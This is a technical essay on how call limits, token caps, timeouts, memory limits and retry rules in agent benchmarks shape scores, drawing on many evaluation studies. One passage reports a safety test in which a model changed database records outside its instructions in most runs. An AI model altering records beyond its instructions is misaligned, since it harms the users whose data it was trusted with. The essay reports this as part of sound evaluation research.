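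Increasing the number of tool descriptions from 8 to 128 lowered the success rate by 12.3 percentage points on average when the harness removed the irrelevant tools after the model's first call to a relevant one. The drop was 17.5 points when all the tools stayed visible throughout. The other changes to the tasks had small or inconsistent effects in the main experiment.

Most of the loss with longer menus coincided with runs hitting the completion cap, so the loss alone does not show that models choose badly from long menus. The share of runs that hit the cap rose from 1.6 per cent with 8 tools to 13.6 per cent with 128. Of the 411 capped runs with 128 tools, 391 ended before the model had made any call. For nine configurations, the provider's data separated reasoning tokens from the rest of the response. Of their 171 cut-off first responses, 120 contained only reasoning, and 95 of those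 came from Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Xu and colleagues then reran the six configurations that hit the cap most often, using both the original cap of 1,024 tokens per response and a larger one of 16,384. The longer menu lowered their scores by 43.7 points under the original cap and by 2.7 points under the larger one. Between 30.6 and 69.8 per cent of each configuration's longer-menu runs hit the original cap, while at most 1.4 per cent hit the larger one. The rerun shows that the cap caused most of the loss in these six configurations, but the 43.7-point drop is not typical, since the researchers picked them for their high truncation rates. The scores of the eight configurations that never hit the cap in the main experiment changed by less than 3 points.

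A smaller increase in the cap might have wrongly suggested that the cap was unimportant. In another experiment, the researchers raised it fourfold for four configurations, two of them chosen for frequent truncation. Those two still hit the cap in 20 to 25 per cent of their longer-menu runs, and their loss shrank only from 23.6 to 21.3 points. Before concluding that the cap is unimportant, an evaluator needs to check that raising it has removed most of the truncation.

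The cap could also change rankings. With 8 tools and short tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 93.1 per cent of runs and Qwen3.8 Max in 73.6 per cent. The longer menu lowered GLM-5.3's success rate by an average of 53.5 points and Qwen3.8 Max's by only 4.9, more than enough to erase GLM-5.3's lead. In the rerun with the larger cap, the longer menu lowered GLM-5.3's rate by just 2.8 points. The same cap was also stricter for some models than for others, because only some providers count reasoning towards it.

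A second result is the drop in success when Xu and colleagues lengthened the chain of records an agent had to follow. The success rate was 91.2 per cent for tasks requiring 2 calls, 87.5 per cent for 6, 85.0 per cent for 14 and zero for 30, with 80 runs across 20 configurations behind each figure. The zero may reflect the token budget rather than a sharp limit on what the models can do. Of the 80 runs that required 30 calls, 69 exceeded the 128,000-token budget, and the harness stopped another 9 because they could no longer succeed. No run executed more than 23 calls, so none came near the call limit of 32.

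The median run on these tasks executed 20 calls and used 132,392 tokens, or about 6,600 per call. At that rate, 30 calls would take nearly 200,000 tokens. The real figure would probably be higher, because the harness resends the growing conversation to the model with every call. The token budget made the task practically impossible for an agent that worked one call at a time.

Xu and colleagues added a simple program that followed the chain of records and issued most of the calls, which confirmed that the tasks were solvable. On a separate set of 30-call tasks, the program raised the success rate from zero to 96.6 per cent across 17 configurations and reduced average token use from 130,468 to 21,159. The models were no better at long tasks than before, but they issued only 1.2 of the 29.9 calls in an average run, so the conversation stayed short. An agent that can write a script to make its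 calls might gain in the same way, if the rule for counting calls allows it.

### How many failures did the limits cause?

Across the 20,408 runs that Xu and colleagues graded exactly, 3,725 failed. They classified each failure by how the run ended:

| How the run ended | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Response reached the completion cap | 1,068 | 28.7% |
| Run exceeded the token budget or call limit | 1,863 | 50.0% |
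| Harness stopped the run because success was impossible | 477 | 12.8% |
| Agent reached a wrong conclusion | 204 | 5.5% |
| Agent broke another rule of the task | 113 | 3.0% |

Adding the first three rows gives the headline figure that 91.5 per cent of failures ended at a limit set by the harness. The 30-call tasks account for 896 of the failures, nearly all from the token budget, but they do not produce the result by themselves. Without them, 2,829 failures remain, of which 89 to 90 per cent still ended at a limit, and the completion cap becomes the largest category.

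The strictness of the limits matters more. The flight task needs at least four calls, so this benchmark's rule would allow six. An agent that repeats its search twice and reads the rules for F3 needs seven and fails, even if it would have booked the right flight. Under the early-stopping rule, some of the agent's own mistakes also count as failures at a limit. Leaving out those early stops lowers the figure from 91.5 to 78.7 per cent.

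The order of classification pushes the figure up further, because when a run both exceeded a limit and contained a wrong conclusion, the harness recorded only the limit. The percentages therefore describe how runs ended and do not establish that higher limits would have made them succeed. There is good evidence that many would have succeeded with a higher completion cap, because the researchers raised it and reran the tasks, but they did not vary the token budget or the call limit. The 91.5 per cent figure is best read as specific to this benchmark's limits, and it gives little reason to expect a similar share elsewhere.

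Failure labels also need careful reading. The grader checked a list of requirements in order and recorded the first one that a run had not met. It labelled 849 failures as tool-selection problems, but none of those runs contained a tool call, and 838 had ended at the completion cap. A developer who saw only the label might try to improve the tool descriptions when the model needed a higher completion cap to finish its first response.

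### Choosing a call limit

To find out what an agent can do, an evaluator needs a limit that rarely stops a promising run. The length of a reference solution is a weak guide to setting that limit. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), the reference solution took 6 to 8 steps and the limit was 40. Claude finished every run in 3 to 9 turns, while GPT-4.1 took 3 to 28. A limit of 10 would have been enough for the reference solution and all of Claude's runs, but it would have cut off some of GPT-4.1's.

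Human performance can also be a poor guide to setting the limit. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) evaluates agents on ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games with a limit of 1,500 actions per level, about 2.6 times the largest human baseline. The researchers thought this might still be restrictive for some games and recommended a higher limit for future evaluations aimed at maximising performance.

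Instead of relying on these guesses, the evaluator can run a sweep, starting with a pilot that includes the configurations that make the most tool calls and doubling the limit until few runs reach it and the ranking stops changing. The truncation rate then helps show how much the chosen limit could still affect scores. Let s be an agent's score and f the share of all its runs that both reached the limit and failed. If the agent does not know the limit, and the runs that already succeeded would still succeed, then its score at any higher limit lies between s and s + f. Under these conditions, a higher limit cannot change the order of two agents if the leader's s is greater than the other agent's s + f.

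In the example with agents A and B, A scores 60 per cent and B scores 30 per cent at a limit of 8 calls. At least 50 per cent of B's runs reach that limit and would succeed with more calls, so a higher limit could raise B's score to 80 per cent or more, and A might lose its lead. The same reasoning suggests that raising the limit above 30 calls could add at most 4.3 points on the larger set of factory questions from Dragic and colleagues, because the agent ran out of calls on only 11 of the 258 questions. This bound is approximate because the agent knew its limit.

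Evaluators should report the truncation rate separately for each configuration. In *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a limit on output tokens ended only 23 of 1,080 runs, but 18 of those came from one of the three hardware setups compared. The evaluators kept all 23 as outcomes under the fixed budget. Removing them would have favoured the setup that reached the limit most often. If several limits apply, evaluators should also report which one ended each run, since raising the call limit would not have helped on the 30-call tasks in *ToolBottleneckBench*.

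Evaluators have good reasons to choose a tight limit. Evaluating one frontier model on all of *EarthVerse* costs more than $2,500, and long runs are not always productive. On that benchmark, the research agent OpenResearcher averaged about 40 turns per task and scored 30.79, while Claude Fable 5 averaged about 14 turns and scored 84.97. These systems differ in much more than run length, but the comparison shows that a long run can mean an agent is repeating steps without making progress. A company that pays for every search may also care more about what an agent achieves in ten calls than in a hundred. Finally, a generous limit lets an agent succeed by trying every possibility.

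Cost is a weaker reason to keep the limit low if agents leave most of a larger allowance unused. Mo and colleagues kept their limit at 10 calls, arguing that doubling it would double the cost. But when they raised the limit from 10 to 20 in their sweep, the average number of calls rose only from 6.8 to 7.7 for MiMo-V2.5, which used the most calls at the higher limit, and from 3.6 to 4.2 for Gemma 4 31B, which used the fewest. Only runs that reach the limit become more expensive when it rises, and a small pilot can show how many there are.

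Tight limits can also make scores noisier. When Xu and colleagues ran their larger-cap experiment twice, the runs gave different outcomes in 17.5 per cent of cases with the small completion cap and 8.1 per cent with the large one. Their cap applied to tokens in a response, so call limits may not have the same effect. But if an agent usually needs about as many calls as it has, small variations in the steps it takes will determine whether it passes or fails.

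If the purpose is to measure efficiency, the evaluator should say so, tell the agent its limit and run it at that limit, because curves computed from uninformed runs don't reflect any planning around the limit. A single pass mark is still a coarse measure, because with a limit of ten, an agent that needs three calls gets the same credit as one that needs nine. The evaluator should therefore report the number of calls per solved task alongside the score. A limit that allows a fixed number of spare calls becomes stricter as tasks get longer. Two spare calls double the allowance on a task that requires two, but add only 7 per cent on a task that requires thirty. Setting the limit at a multiple of the minimum would keep the proportion of slack constant, provided that someone can establish the minimum for every task.

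## How do timeouts and memory limits change what is measured?

Unlike a call limit, a time limit can end a run for reasons other than what the agent did, such as a busy model provider, a slow network or a tool that took longer than usual. Two runs with exactly the same calls can therefore get different grades. Memory limits cause a related problem, because a command that works on one machine can crash on another.

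### Where the time goes

Evaluators can set timeouts on a tool call, a model request, a whole run and the grader. After a tool timeout, the run usually continues. If `search_flights` takes too long, the agent receives an error message and can try a narrower search. In *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) built a harness that also returns any output a command produced before the timeout, so the agent can distinguish a slow test suite from one that never started. After a request timeout, the agent has nothing new to read, and evaluators have to decide whether the harness should resend the request. A grader timeout can fail a correct solution after the agent has finished, so evaluators need to check that the grader has more than enough time.

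*scBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses two of these timeouts. The benchmark has 394 problems that involve analysing single-cell data, mostly on gene activity. Each shell command can take up to 300 seconds and each run up to 600, so two slow commands can use up a whole run. Claude Opus 4.6 took about 303 seconds per problem and GPT-5.1 about 94, so the run timeout left Opus much less spare time. Opus still had the highest accuracy, at 52.8 per cent against 37.9 for GPT-5.1, but a longer limit might have raised its score.

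The length of a run is a sum over its turns:

T = Σₜ (qₜ + gₜ + xₜ + wₜ)

Here qₜ is the time spent in queues, gₜ the time the model takes to generate its response, xₜ the time the tools take to run, and wₜ the wait before retries. If the harness runs several calls in parallel, xₜ is the time until the slowest call finishes. Cached responses usually reduce xₜ.

Suppose the run timeout is 900 seconds and an agent needs 30 turns. At 10 seconds per turn, it finishes in 300 seconds. At 40 seconds per turn, it would need 1,200 seconds, so the harness cuts it off during turn 23.

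A turn can take 40 seconds instead of 10 because the model writes 1,600 tokens instead of 400, because the provider generates the same 400 tokens at a quarter of the speed, or because the request waits 30 seconds in a queue. Only the first is a change in the agent's behavior, but the harness logs the same timeout in all three cases.

Gupta and colleagues found delays of this kind in their logs from Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks. When the provider could not keep up with all the runs in progress at once, slow responses and retries used up time meant for solving the task. Tasks running on the same machine also shared its network bandwidth, which slowed the software downloads that begin nearly every task and left the agents less time to work.

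Letting the model send several commands in a single turn can save time. This helped Gemini and Grok models. Claude models had fewer exchanges with the computer but reasoned for longer, so the saving was less clear.

### What happens to unfinished work

When a run times out, the agent may already have written an answer file or made some of the right changes to a database. Workman and colleagues grade whatever answer file exists at that point and give zero if there is none. TML-Bench, whose agents also produce a file, marks the run as timed out even if the file exists. An agent that saves a correct answer after five minutes and is still checking it when time runs out would pass under the first rule but fail under the second.

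Terminal-Bench's grader checks the state in which the agent left the computer, so a run that timed out can still pass. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11.8 per cent of the timed-out runs graded in the study passed. If a third of an agent's runs timed out and passed at that rate, failing them all automatically would lower its score by about 4 points.

Grading unfinished work rewards agents that save a provisional answer early. This habit is useful when a partial result has value, but an agent can plan for the timeout only if it has been told the rule and can check the time. A model has no clock of its own, so the harness has to supply the time, for example through a tool or as a line in each observation.

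### Extending the time limit

Each Terminal-Bench task has its own limits on time, memory and processors. Task writers based these limits on their own resource use, and some were too tight. Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 and released the result as Terminal-Bench 2.1. Eight of the 28 had problems with the environment or its resource limits. Where a limit was too tight, they raised it to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the grader needed.

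This margin ensures that the task is possible, but an agent also has to find the solution, which can take far longer than running it. On the repaired benchmark with its default limits, more than half of failed runs timed out. The share ranged from 18 per cent in Google's Gemini CLI to 68 per cent in Anthropic's Claude Code. These two harnesses ran different models, so the figures don't show which harness is slower.

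The researchers also broke down the results by agent, excluding the roughly 27 per cent of runs that ended in infrastructure errors. Among the weakest agents, timeouts were more common than wrong answers.

As with call limits, a longer time limit could raise the score by at most the share of runs that time out and fail. To measure the actual gain, the researchers gave a subset of agents up to 32 times the original limit. An agent could still stop as soon as it finished, so only the slower runs used the extra time.

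Few timeouts remained at the longest time limit, except with the small Qwen 3.5 models, so most of the remaining failures had other causes. Qwen 3.5 9B, Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B solved many more tasks as the limit rose, but they levelled off below the stronger models.

GLM 5.1 and GPT 5.4 both solved a large share of the tasks, but GLM 5.1 needed much less time and fewer tokens than GPT 5.4. Some of its speed may come from its harness, because GLM 5.1 ran in Claude Code while the other five models ran in Terminus-2, a simpler harness. The comparison uses pass@k, so its figures are higher than pass@1 figures would be.

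To isolate the effect of the harness, the researchers ran the same OpenAI models in both Terminus-2 and Codex, OpenAI's own harness. At the default time limit, GPT 5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex, and GPT 5.4 mini scored about 30 points higher. When the time limit was 32 times as long, most of the gap for GPT 5.4 closed, and the gap for GPT 5.4 mini shrank to 5 points.

Most of Codex's lead at the default limit therefore came from speed. Terminus-2 mostly makes GPT 5.4 take longer to solve these tasks, but the default scores alone could suggest that it prevents the model from solving them. The total time does not show whether the delay comes from more turns, longer responses or more waiting, and each would need a different fix.

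### Shortening the limit on saved runs

Evaluators can estimate the effect of a shorter time limit from saved runs, as they can with call limits. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with three open models, mostly on questions in mathematics and science. The models either answered in a single response or worked in one of three agent harnesses, OpenClaw, OpenCode and ZeroClaw. The original time limit was about 9,300 seconds. The study rescored the runs at 17 lower limits, counting a correct answer as wrong if it arrived after the lower limit.

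For 35 of the 36 combinations of model, benchmark and system, at least one lower limit preserved 99 per cent of the original accuracy. A combination is counted among the 35 even if the only limit that did so was just below the original, so the result does not show that most of the lower limits were harmless. The exception was Qwen3.5-27B in OpenCode on a set of graduate-level science questions, where even 9,300 seconds may have been too short.

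Rankings also held steady in all eight groups where the researchers could compare at least two limits. However, they included only limits at which all four systems kept at least 99 per cent of their accuracy. Such small losses can reorder only systems that were nearly tied, so this result is little evidence that rankings would hold under tighter limits.

The timings suggest that tighter limits would affect the systems differently:

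| System | Mean time | Median time | One run in ten took longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 683 s | 429 s | 1,124 s |
| OpenClaw | 577 s | 265 s | 1,635 s |
| OpenCode | 531 s | 217 s | 1,450 s |
| ZeroClaw | 513 s | 259 s | 1,190 s |

These figures are averages over nine combinations of model and benchmark, with 6,848 runs for each system. Direct answering was the slowest by mean and median, but OpenClaw had more very long runs. On these averages, a 20-minute limit would cut off more OpenClaw runs than direct-answering runs. An evaluator choosing a limit therefore needs to look at each configuration's slowest runs as well as its average.

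A token limit cannot replace a time limit. On competition mathematics, Qwen3.5-27B produced 24.6 per cent fewer output tokens in OpenCode than when it answered directly, but took 49.6 per cent longer. On the science questions, Gemma-4-31B-IT produced more tokens in ZeroClaw than when it answered directly, but finished sooner. The serving conditions were not fully matched, so these differences do not measure the effect of the harness itself.

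### Removing time and memory limits together

Gupta and colleagues ran 13 commercial models on Terminal-Bench 2 under its standard time and memory limits, and then without them. They ran each model five times on all 89 tasks under both conditions and put the typical gain at 5 to 10 percentage points. The results for individual models vary more than this, from 0.7 to 11.9 points, with an average of 5.6. Six of the models show how uneven the effect was:

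| Model | Pass@1 with limits | Pass@1 without limits | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 74.6% | 11.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 83.1% | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | 68.8% | 73.7% | 4.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 76.0% | 3.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.6% | 43.4% | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 41.8% | 42.5% | 0.7 |

GPT-5.2-codex led GPT-5.2 by 6.1 points with the limits and trailed it by 0.9 points without them. Each score has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 4 points either side, so the order of these two models is uncertain in both conditions. The two weakest models gained the least from removing the limits, probably because they could not solve many of the harder tasks even with more time.

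Most of the gain came from a few tasks, including `gpt2-codegolf` and `torch-pipeline-parallelism`, that repeatedly timed out under the limits but succeeded reliably without them. In Terminal-Bench 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues repaired these two tasks by raising only the memory limit, and the average pass rate rose from 15.0 to 18.3 per cent on `gpt2-codegolf` and from 8.3 to 10.0 per cent on `torch-pipeline-parallelism`. Time may therefore have been the more important limit on these tasks, although the two studies used different harnesses and the repaired tasks still had a memory limit.

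### Memory and processor limits

In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic varied only the memory and processor limits. It began the work when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6 per cent of the benchmark's tasks were failing because of errors in the containers, the isolated environments in which the agents worked. Most of these errors were unrelated to the model's ability to solve the task.

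The cause was how Anthropic's system enforced the limits. A container has a guaranteed allocation, which the system reserves in advance, and a hard limit at which the system kills it. Anthropic had set both to the amount that the benchmark specified, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run. The leaderboard followed the same written specification but used a service that let containers temporarily exceed their allocation.

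Anthropic then compared six configurations, from strict enforcement (1x) to no limit, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks:

| Resources | Infrastructure failure rate | Success rate compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1x, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| 3x | 2.1% | No clear difference (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | About 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Up to 3x, the extra resources prevented crashes without clearly raising the score, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above 3x, infrastructure failures fell by another 1.6 percentage points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every run that no longer crashed had passed, this would explain less than half of the gain. The rest suggests that agents used the extra resources to solve tasks in ways that had not worked before.

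The task `bn-fit-modify`, which involves fitting a Bayesian network (a type of statistical model), shows how a tight memory limit can favour one approach over another. Some language models begin by installing a standard set of data-science packages, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch with Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. Both approaches can succeed under a generous limit.

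This also makes it hard to decide what counts as an infrastructure failure. A momentary spike that kills a container is a fault in the setup, but a crash during a large installation results partly from the agent's choice, especially if the agent could have checked how much memory it had. The system may log both as the same out-of-memory error.

Giving an agent more processor cores without raising the memory limit can also make a task harder by causing memory failures. Buchanan and colleagues describe an earlier audit of Terminal-Bench in which the AI company Z.ai limited the number of cores visible in `caffe-cifar-10` because parallel builds were running out of memory.

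Memory had a smaller effect on SWE-bench, where agents fix problems in existing software projects. Anthropic ran 227 of its problems ten times each, with up to five times the baseline memory. Scores rose with memory, but only by 1.54 points at the largest amount. These tasks use fewer resources, so the 6-point spread on Terminal-Bench is a poor guide to other benchmarks.

Anthropic recommends specifying the guaranteed resource allocation and the hard limit separately, and choosing them so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it suggests a hard limit of three times the specified resources. This method requires enough runs, because with only a few, almost any difference will fall within the noise. Anthropic also advises being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their resource settings.

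### Clocks that leave out waiting

An evaluator can exclude some delays from the time limit instead of extending it to allow for a slow provider. Inspect has a working-time limit as well as an ordinary time limit. Its documentation defines working time as clock time minus the time spent on failed model requests, such as those a provider refuses because of a rate limit, and on waiting for shared resources such as containers. If a request waits in the provider's queue and then succeeds, all of that time still counts. The harness may also count the delay from failed requests as working time if the provider's client software retries them without reporting the failures.

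In some tasks, a slow agent can fail even if the run doesn't time out. *ARE* (2025), from Meta Superintelligence Labs, introduces Gaia2, a benchmark set on a simulated smartphone with apps for email, messages and calendars. The simulated clock keeps moving while the agent works, and new events can arrive. In one task, the agent must message colleagues to ask who will order a cab, and order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. An agent that thinks for too long will order the cab late and fail.

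If Gaia2's simulated clock followed real time, an outage at the model provider would also make the agent late. The default generation-time mode pauses the simulation while the model responds, then moves it forward by the time the response took, excluding time lost to repeated server errors. In instant mode, every action takes one simulated second, however long the model needed.

The clocks treat a slow turn differently depending on the cause. Suppose one turn has 10 seconds of generation and 30 seconds of failed requests, while another has 40 seconds of generation. Ignoring the time that tools take, the clocks would advance as follows:

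| Clock | 10 s generation, 30 s failed requests | 40 s generation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clock | 40 s | 40 s |
| Inspect's working time | 10 s | 40 s |
| Gaia2's generation-time mode | 10 s | 40 s |
| Gaia2's instant mode | 1 s | 1 s |

On the 160 Gaia2 scenarios that depend on timing, two leading models from 2025 ranked differently depending on whether the clock counted the time they spent generating responses. In generation-time mode, which counts it, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 8.2 per cent and GPT-5 with high reasoning effort scored zero. In instant mode, which does not, they scored 26.7 and 34.4 per cent. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort often chose the right actions but took too long. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning responded faster and gained less from instant mode.

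Some of the remaining failures may come from the harness, which allows only one tool call per step. Some scenarios require several actions within a short period, and Meta's researchers say the one-call limit makes some of these scenarios difficult or even impossible, whichever clock the evaluator uses.

### Is speed part of ability?

People who use agents often care how long they take. An agent that orders a cab ten minutes late has failed, and a programmer may prefer a tool that fixes a bug in five minutes to one that needs an hour. Agents also affect their speed by choosing how much to reason, which commands to run and when to stop checking. If the evaluator ignores time, an agent is not penalized for wasting it.

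But a provider's speed also depends on its hardware and on how many other customers it is serving. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because response times did, although it did not measure the effect. It also points out that a model's developer can reserve hardware for its own evaluations, which outside evaluators cannot easily do. Under a tight time limit, the developer may therefore get a higher score than an outside evaluator with the same model, harness and tasks.

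Meta's researchers take a position between these views, treating generation speed as a property of the model and server failures as a property of the infrastructure. The first claim is hard to defend, because the same model can run at different speeds on different hardware. Generation-time mode measures how long the response took to reach the evaluator, so it still penalises a model whose provider is slow but reliable.

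Their results for GPT-5 show that the amount of reasoning matters too. In generation-time mode, the model scored 5.2 per cent on the timing scenarios with minimal reasoning, 2.3 per cent with low reasoning and zero with high reasoning. The extra reasoning is a much more likely explanation for this decline than the provider's general speed, since all three settings use the same model.

Part of the disagreement is about whether the score describes the model or the whole configuration. A configuration includes the serving route, so it is reasonable to say that one configuration is faster than another, but harder to justify attributing the whole difference to the model. If a company plans to use an agent through a particular provider and has a real deadline, a limit on ordinary clock time is appropriate, and repeating the test at different times of day will show how much the provider's load matters.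 A test of what a model can solve at all needs a generous time limit, for the same reason that it needs a generous call limit.

A third option keeps a time limit but assumes the same generation speed for every model. The evaluator chooses a speed v in tokens per second and calculates

T′ = Σₜ (nₜ / v + xₜ)

where nₜ is the number of tokens the model generated in turn t and xₜ is again the time the tools took. In the 30-turn example, suppose v is 40 tokens per second and the tools take almost no time. An agent that writes 400 tokens per turn finishes in 300 seconds even if its provider is slow, while one that writes 1,600 tokens per turn still times out. The drawback is that small models often generate tokens faster than large ones on the same hardware, and this clock removes that real advantage.

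## When should a failed call or run be retried?

After a tool call times out, the harness can resend it, return an error to the agent or end the run, and each choice can change the score. If the tool changes something outside the conversation, resending the call can also do harm.

### Four things called a retry

Papers and software documentation use "retry" for four different actions. If a provider refuses a model request because too many arrived in the same minute, the client (the library that sends requests to the provider) waits and resends it. If `get_fare_rules` times out, the harness can resend the same call. Or the harness can return the error to the agent, which can call the tool again, change the arguments or move on. The evaluator can also discard the run and start the task again from the snapshot.

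| Action | Who decides | Does the agent see the error? | Should it use the call budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client resends a model request | The client library, often under default settings | No | No, because it is not a tool call |
| Harness resends a tool call | The harness | Only if every attempt fails | No, unless the budget stands for money or load on the tool |
| Agent calls the tool again | The model | Yes, if the harness returns it | Yes, because it is a new decision |
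| Evaluator reruns the task | The evaluator | No, the new run has no memory of the old one | The new run gets a full budget, and the evaluator reports the rerun |

An agent can decide sensibly whether to retry a failed call only if it receives the error. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) ran agents repeatedly on a simulated company database to see how often they damaged records. The harness gave the model an empty object whenever a tool call failed, including after a 30-second timeout. In the flight task, an agent that gets an empty object from `search_flights` could reasonably conclude that there are no flights. Khurdi considers the damage counts unaffected because they come from the database, not from what the agent saw. The counts are correct for that harness, but a model that received the real errors might have acted differently.

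### Why a booking is not safe to resend

If `book_flight` times out, the booking may already have gone through. The harness can't detect whether the reply was lost, the request never arrived, or the server is still processing it. Resending the call could therefore buy a second ticket, and the agent would fail because of the harness's retry.

A plain "timed out" error does not solve the problem, because an agent that takes it to mean "not booked" will call `book_flight` again. A better error message would be that the outcome is unknown. The agent then needs a way to check, such as a tool that lists its reservations, but the flight task does not have one.

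An idempotency key makes it safe to resend a booking request. The harness creates a unique key for each booking and attaches it to every attempt to make that booking. When the server first receives the key, it makes the booking and stores the key with the result. If the same key arrives again, the server returns the stored result without booking again. The server must save the key and the booking in a single database transaction, because a crash between two separate saves could leave a booking with no key. It must also hold or refuse a second request with the same key that arrives while the first is still in progress.

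An idempotency key prevents duplicates only among requests that carry the same key. If the harness creates a new key for every call the model requests, an agent that sees an error after a successful booking and calls `book_flight` again will still buy a second ticket. The harness could instead build the key from the passenger and flight, but this would also block a deliberate second booking with the same details.

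Some servers don't support idempotency keys. In a simulated airline, the harness can check the database before resending a call, because the evaluator controls the database. With a real airline, it is safer not to resend the call until someone has checked the reservation. Rerunning the task doesn't help, because restoring a snapshot can't cancel a real ticket.

### Backoff and retry caps

Even a safe request should not go out again immediately, because the extra traffic can keep an overloaded server overloaded. The usual solution is exponential backoff, which doubles the maximum wait after each failure. The wait before retry k is

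wₖ = u · min(w_max, b · 2ᵏ⁻¹)

where b is the longest possible first wait, w_max is a ceiling on later waits, and u is a random number between 0 and 1. The random factor is called jitter. Without it, fifty parallel runs that the provider refused at the same moment would all come back at the same moment. With b set to one second and a high ceiling, five retries wait at most 31 seconds in total, which may be too short for a rate limit that resets every minute. The waiting also counts towards an ordinary run timeout.

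A retry cap limits how many times the software resends a request. If each attempt fails independently with probability 0.1, the probability that three attempts all fail is 0.001. During an outage, failures are not independent, so a higher cap mostly adds waiting. Caps at different levels also multiply. If the client makes up to three attempts and the harness calls the client up to three times, one model response can take nine requests.

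### Failed model requests

Khurdi audited the evaluation software for places where it catches an error and then retries, substitutes a default or drops the result, and found 76 of them in 22 files. One was in the model client, which tried each request up to three times, with backoff and jitter, and kept no record of failed attempts. Khurdi judged this harmless because the retries stay within one run, which still counts once, the software records an error if all three attempts fail, and it never chooses the best of several runs.

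This argument is convincing for random network faults. The model ran at a temperature of 0.6, so the second response may differ from the lost one, as Khurdi acknowledges, but it is another sample from the same distribution. However, the client retried after any kind of error, and the argument is weaker for errors that depend on the response. If long responses time out more often, resending favors short ones. If the client also raises an error when it can't parse a response, three attempts would reduce a 10 per cent rate of malformed responses to 0.1 per cent and hide a weakness in the model. Evaluators can check for these problems only if the log includes every attempt.

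Failed requests can also make an agent look worse than it is. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) describes a simulation in which four copies of a model each run one company in a supply chain and decide how much to order in each of 12 periods. In the first round, a response could contain up to 4,000 tokens, and the software retried a failed request up to five times. If the request still failed, the environment entered an order of zero and logged a rule violation. This happened in 22 of 288 decisions for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 8 of 288 for GPT-6 Luna. The main measure was how much more a company's orders varied than customer demand, so the false zeros inflated both that measure and the number of violations.

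GPT-6 Luna had hit a limit of 20 requests per minute, while DeepSeek's responses had reached the token cap. For the second round, Amar raised the cap to 12,000 tokens, lengthened the backoff and ran fewer requests in parallel. Luna then had one failed request, because its output was malformed. DeepSeek had seven, and in each it used all 12,000 tokens on hidden reasoning and gave no answer. When failed requests were recorded separately, each model had only one real violation in 288 decisions.

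Amar recommends reporting separately how often an agent never made a decision. This is a good rule, but not every missing decision is an infrastructure failure. Luna's rate-limit errors came from how the evaluator scheduled the requests, but DeepSeek's seven empty responses came from the model's behavior under the cap. A company using the same configuration would also have received no order, so excluding the empty responses would make the configuration look more reliable than it is.

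### How reruns raise scores

Suppose a run succeeds with probability 0.5, gives a wrong answer with probability 0.3 and gives no gradable answer with probability 0.2. If the evaluator reruns the task once whenever there is nothing to grade, the probability of success becomes

0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6

With unlimited reruns, the first agent's score approaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 0.625. A second agent succeeds with probability 0.55 and leaves nothing to grade only 2 per cent of the time, so one rerun raises its score to 0.561. It therefore ranks below the first agent under the rerun rule, even though it is better on a single attempt.

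The right score for the first agent depends on why the answers are missing. If the provider failed at random, the agent would have solved 62.5 per cent of tasks on a reliable service, so 60 per cent is a better estimate of its ability than 50. If the agent forgot to save its answer, a user would have received nothing, so 50 per cent is the right score.

The harness that Khurdi audited originally reran the whole task up to five times after any error, with a new random seed each time, and kept only the last result. Khurdi calls this hidden resampling and changed the setting so that each task ran once.

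In a safety test, a rule that replaces runs ending in an error can remove the behavior the evaluator is looking for. In one task, which involved reassigning customer cases, Mistral Small 24B changed records outside its instructions in 10 of 16 runs. Nine of those 10 runs ended in an error, and the model made such changes in only one of the seven runs without an error. Replacing the runs with errors would probably have brought the rate much closer to 1 in 7 than to 10 in 16, though seven runs are too few for a precise estimate.

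Reruns can bias a score even when every interruption is a genuine infrastructure failure. A struggling agent usually takes longer, so a server has more time to fail during its run. Suppose half of all runs would succeed without interruptions, and that interruptions stop 5 per cent of the runs that would succeed and 20 per cent of the runs that would fail. Out of 1,000 runs, 475 successes and 400 failures finish. If the evaluator replaces each interrupted run until one finishes, the expected score is 475 / 875, or 54.3 per cent, instead of the true 50 per cent.

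It might seem that the evaluator could avoid this by rerunning the whole block, meaning the full set of tasks for one configuration. Whether that works depends on the kind of interruption:

| Treatment of interrupted runs | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 47.5% |
| Drop them, or replace each one until a run finishes | 54.3% |
| Rerun the whole block until it has no interruptions | 54.3% |
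| Replace them after a single outage that does not recur | 53.8% |
| Rerun the whole block after such an outage | 50.0% |

The first three rows assume that interruptions affect each run independently and keep occurring. Rerunning a block until it has no interruptions then selects for easy runs just as much as replacing interrupted runs one at a time. The last two rows assume a single outage whose timing is unrelated to the results, so rerunning the whole block gives an unbiased sample. If interruptions were equally common among successes and failures, replacing only the interrupted runs would cause no bias either.

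### How published evaluations handle reruns

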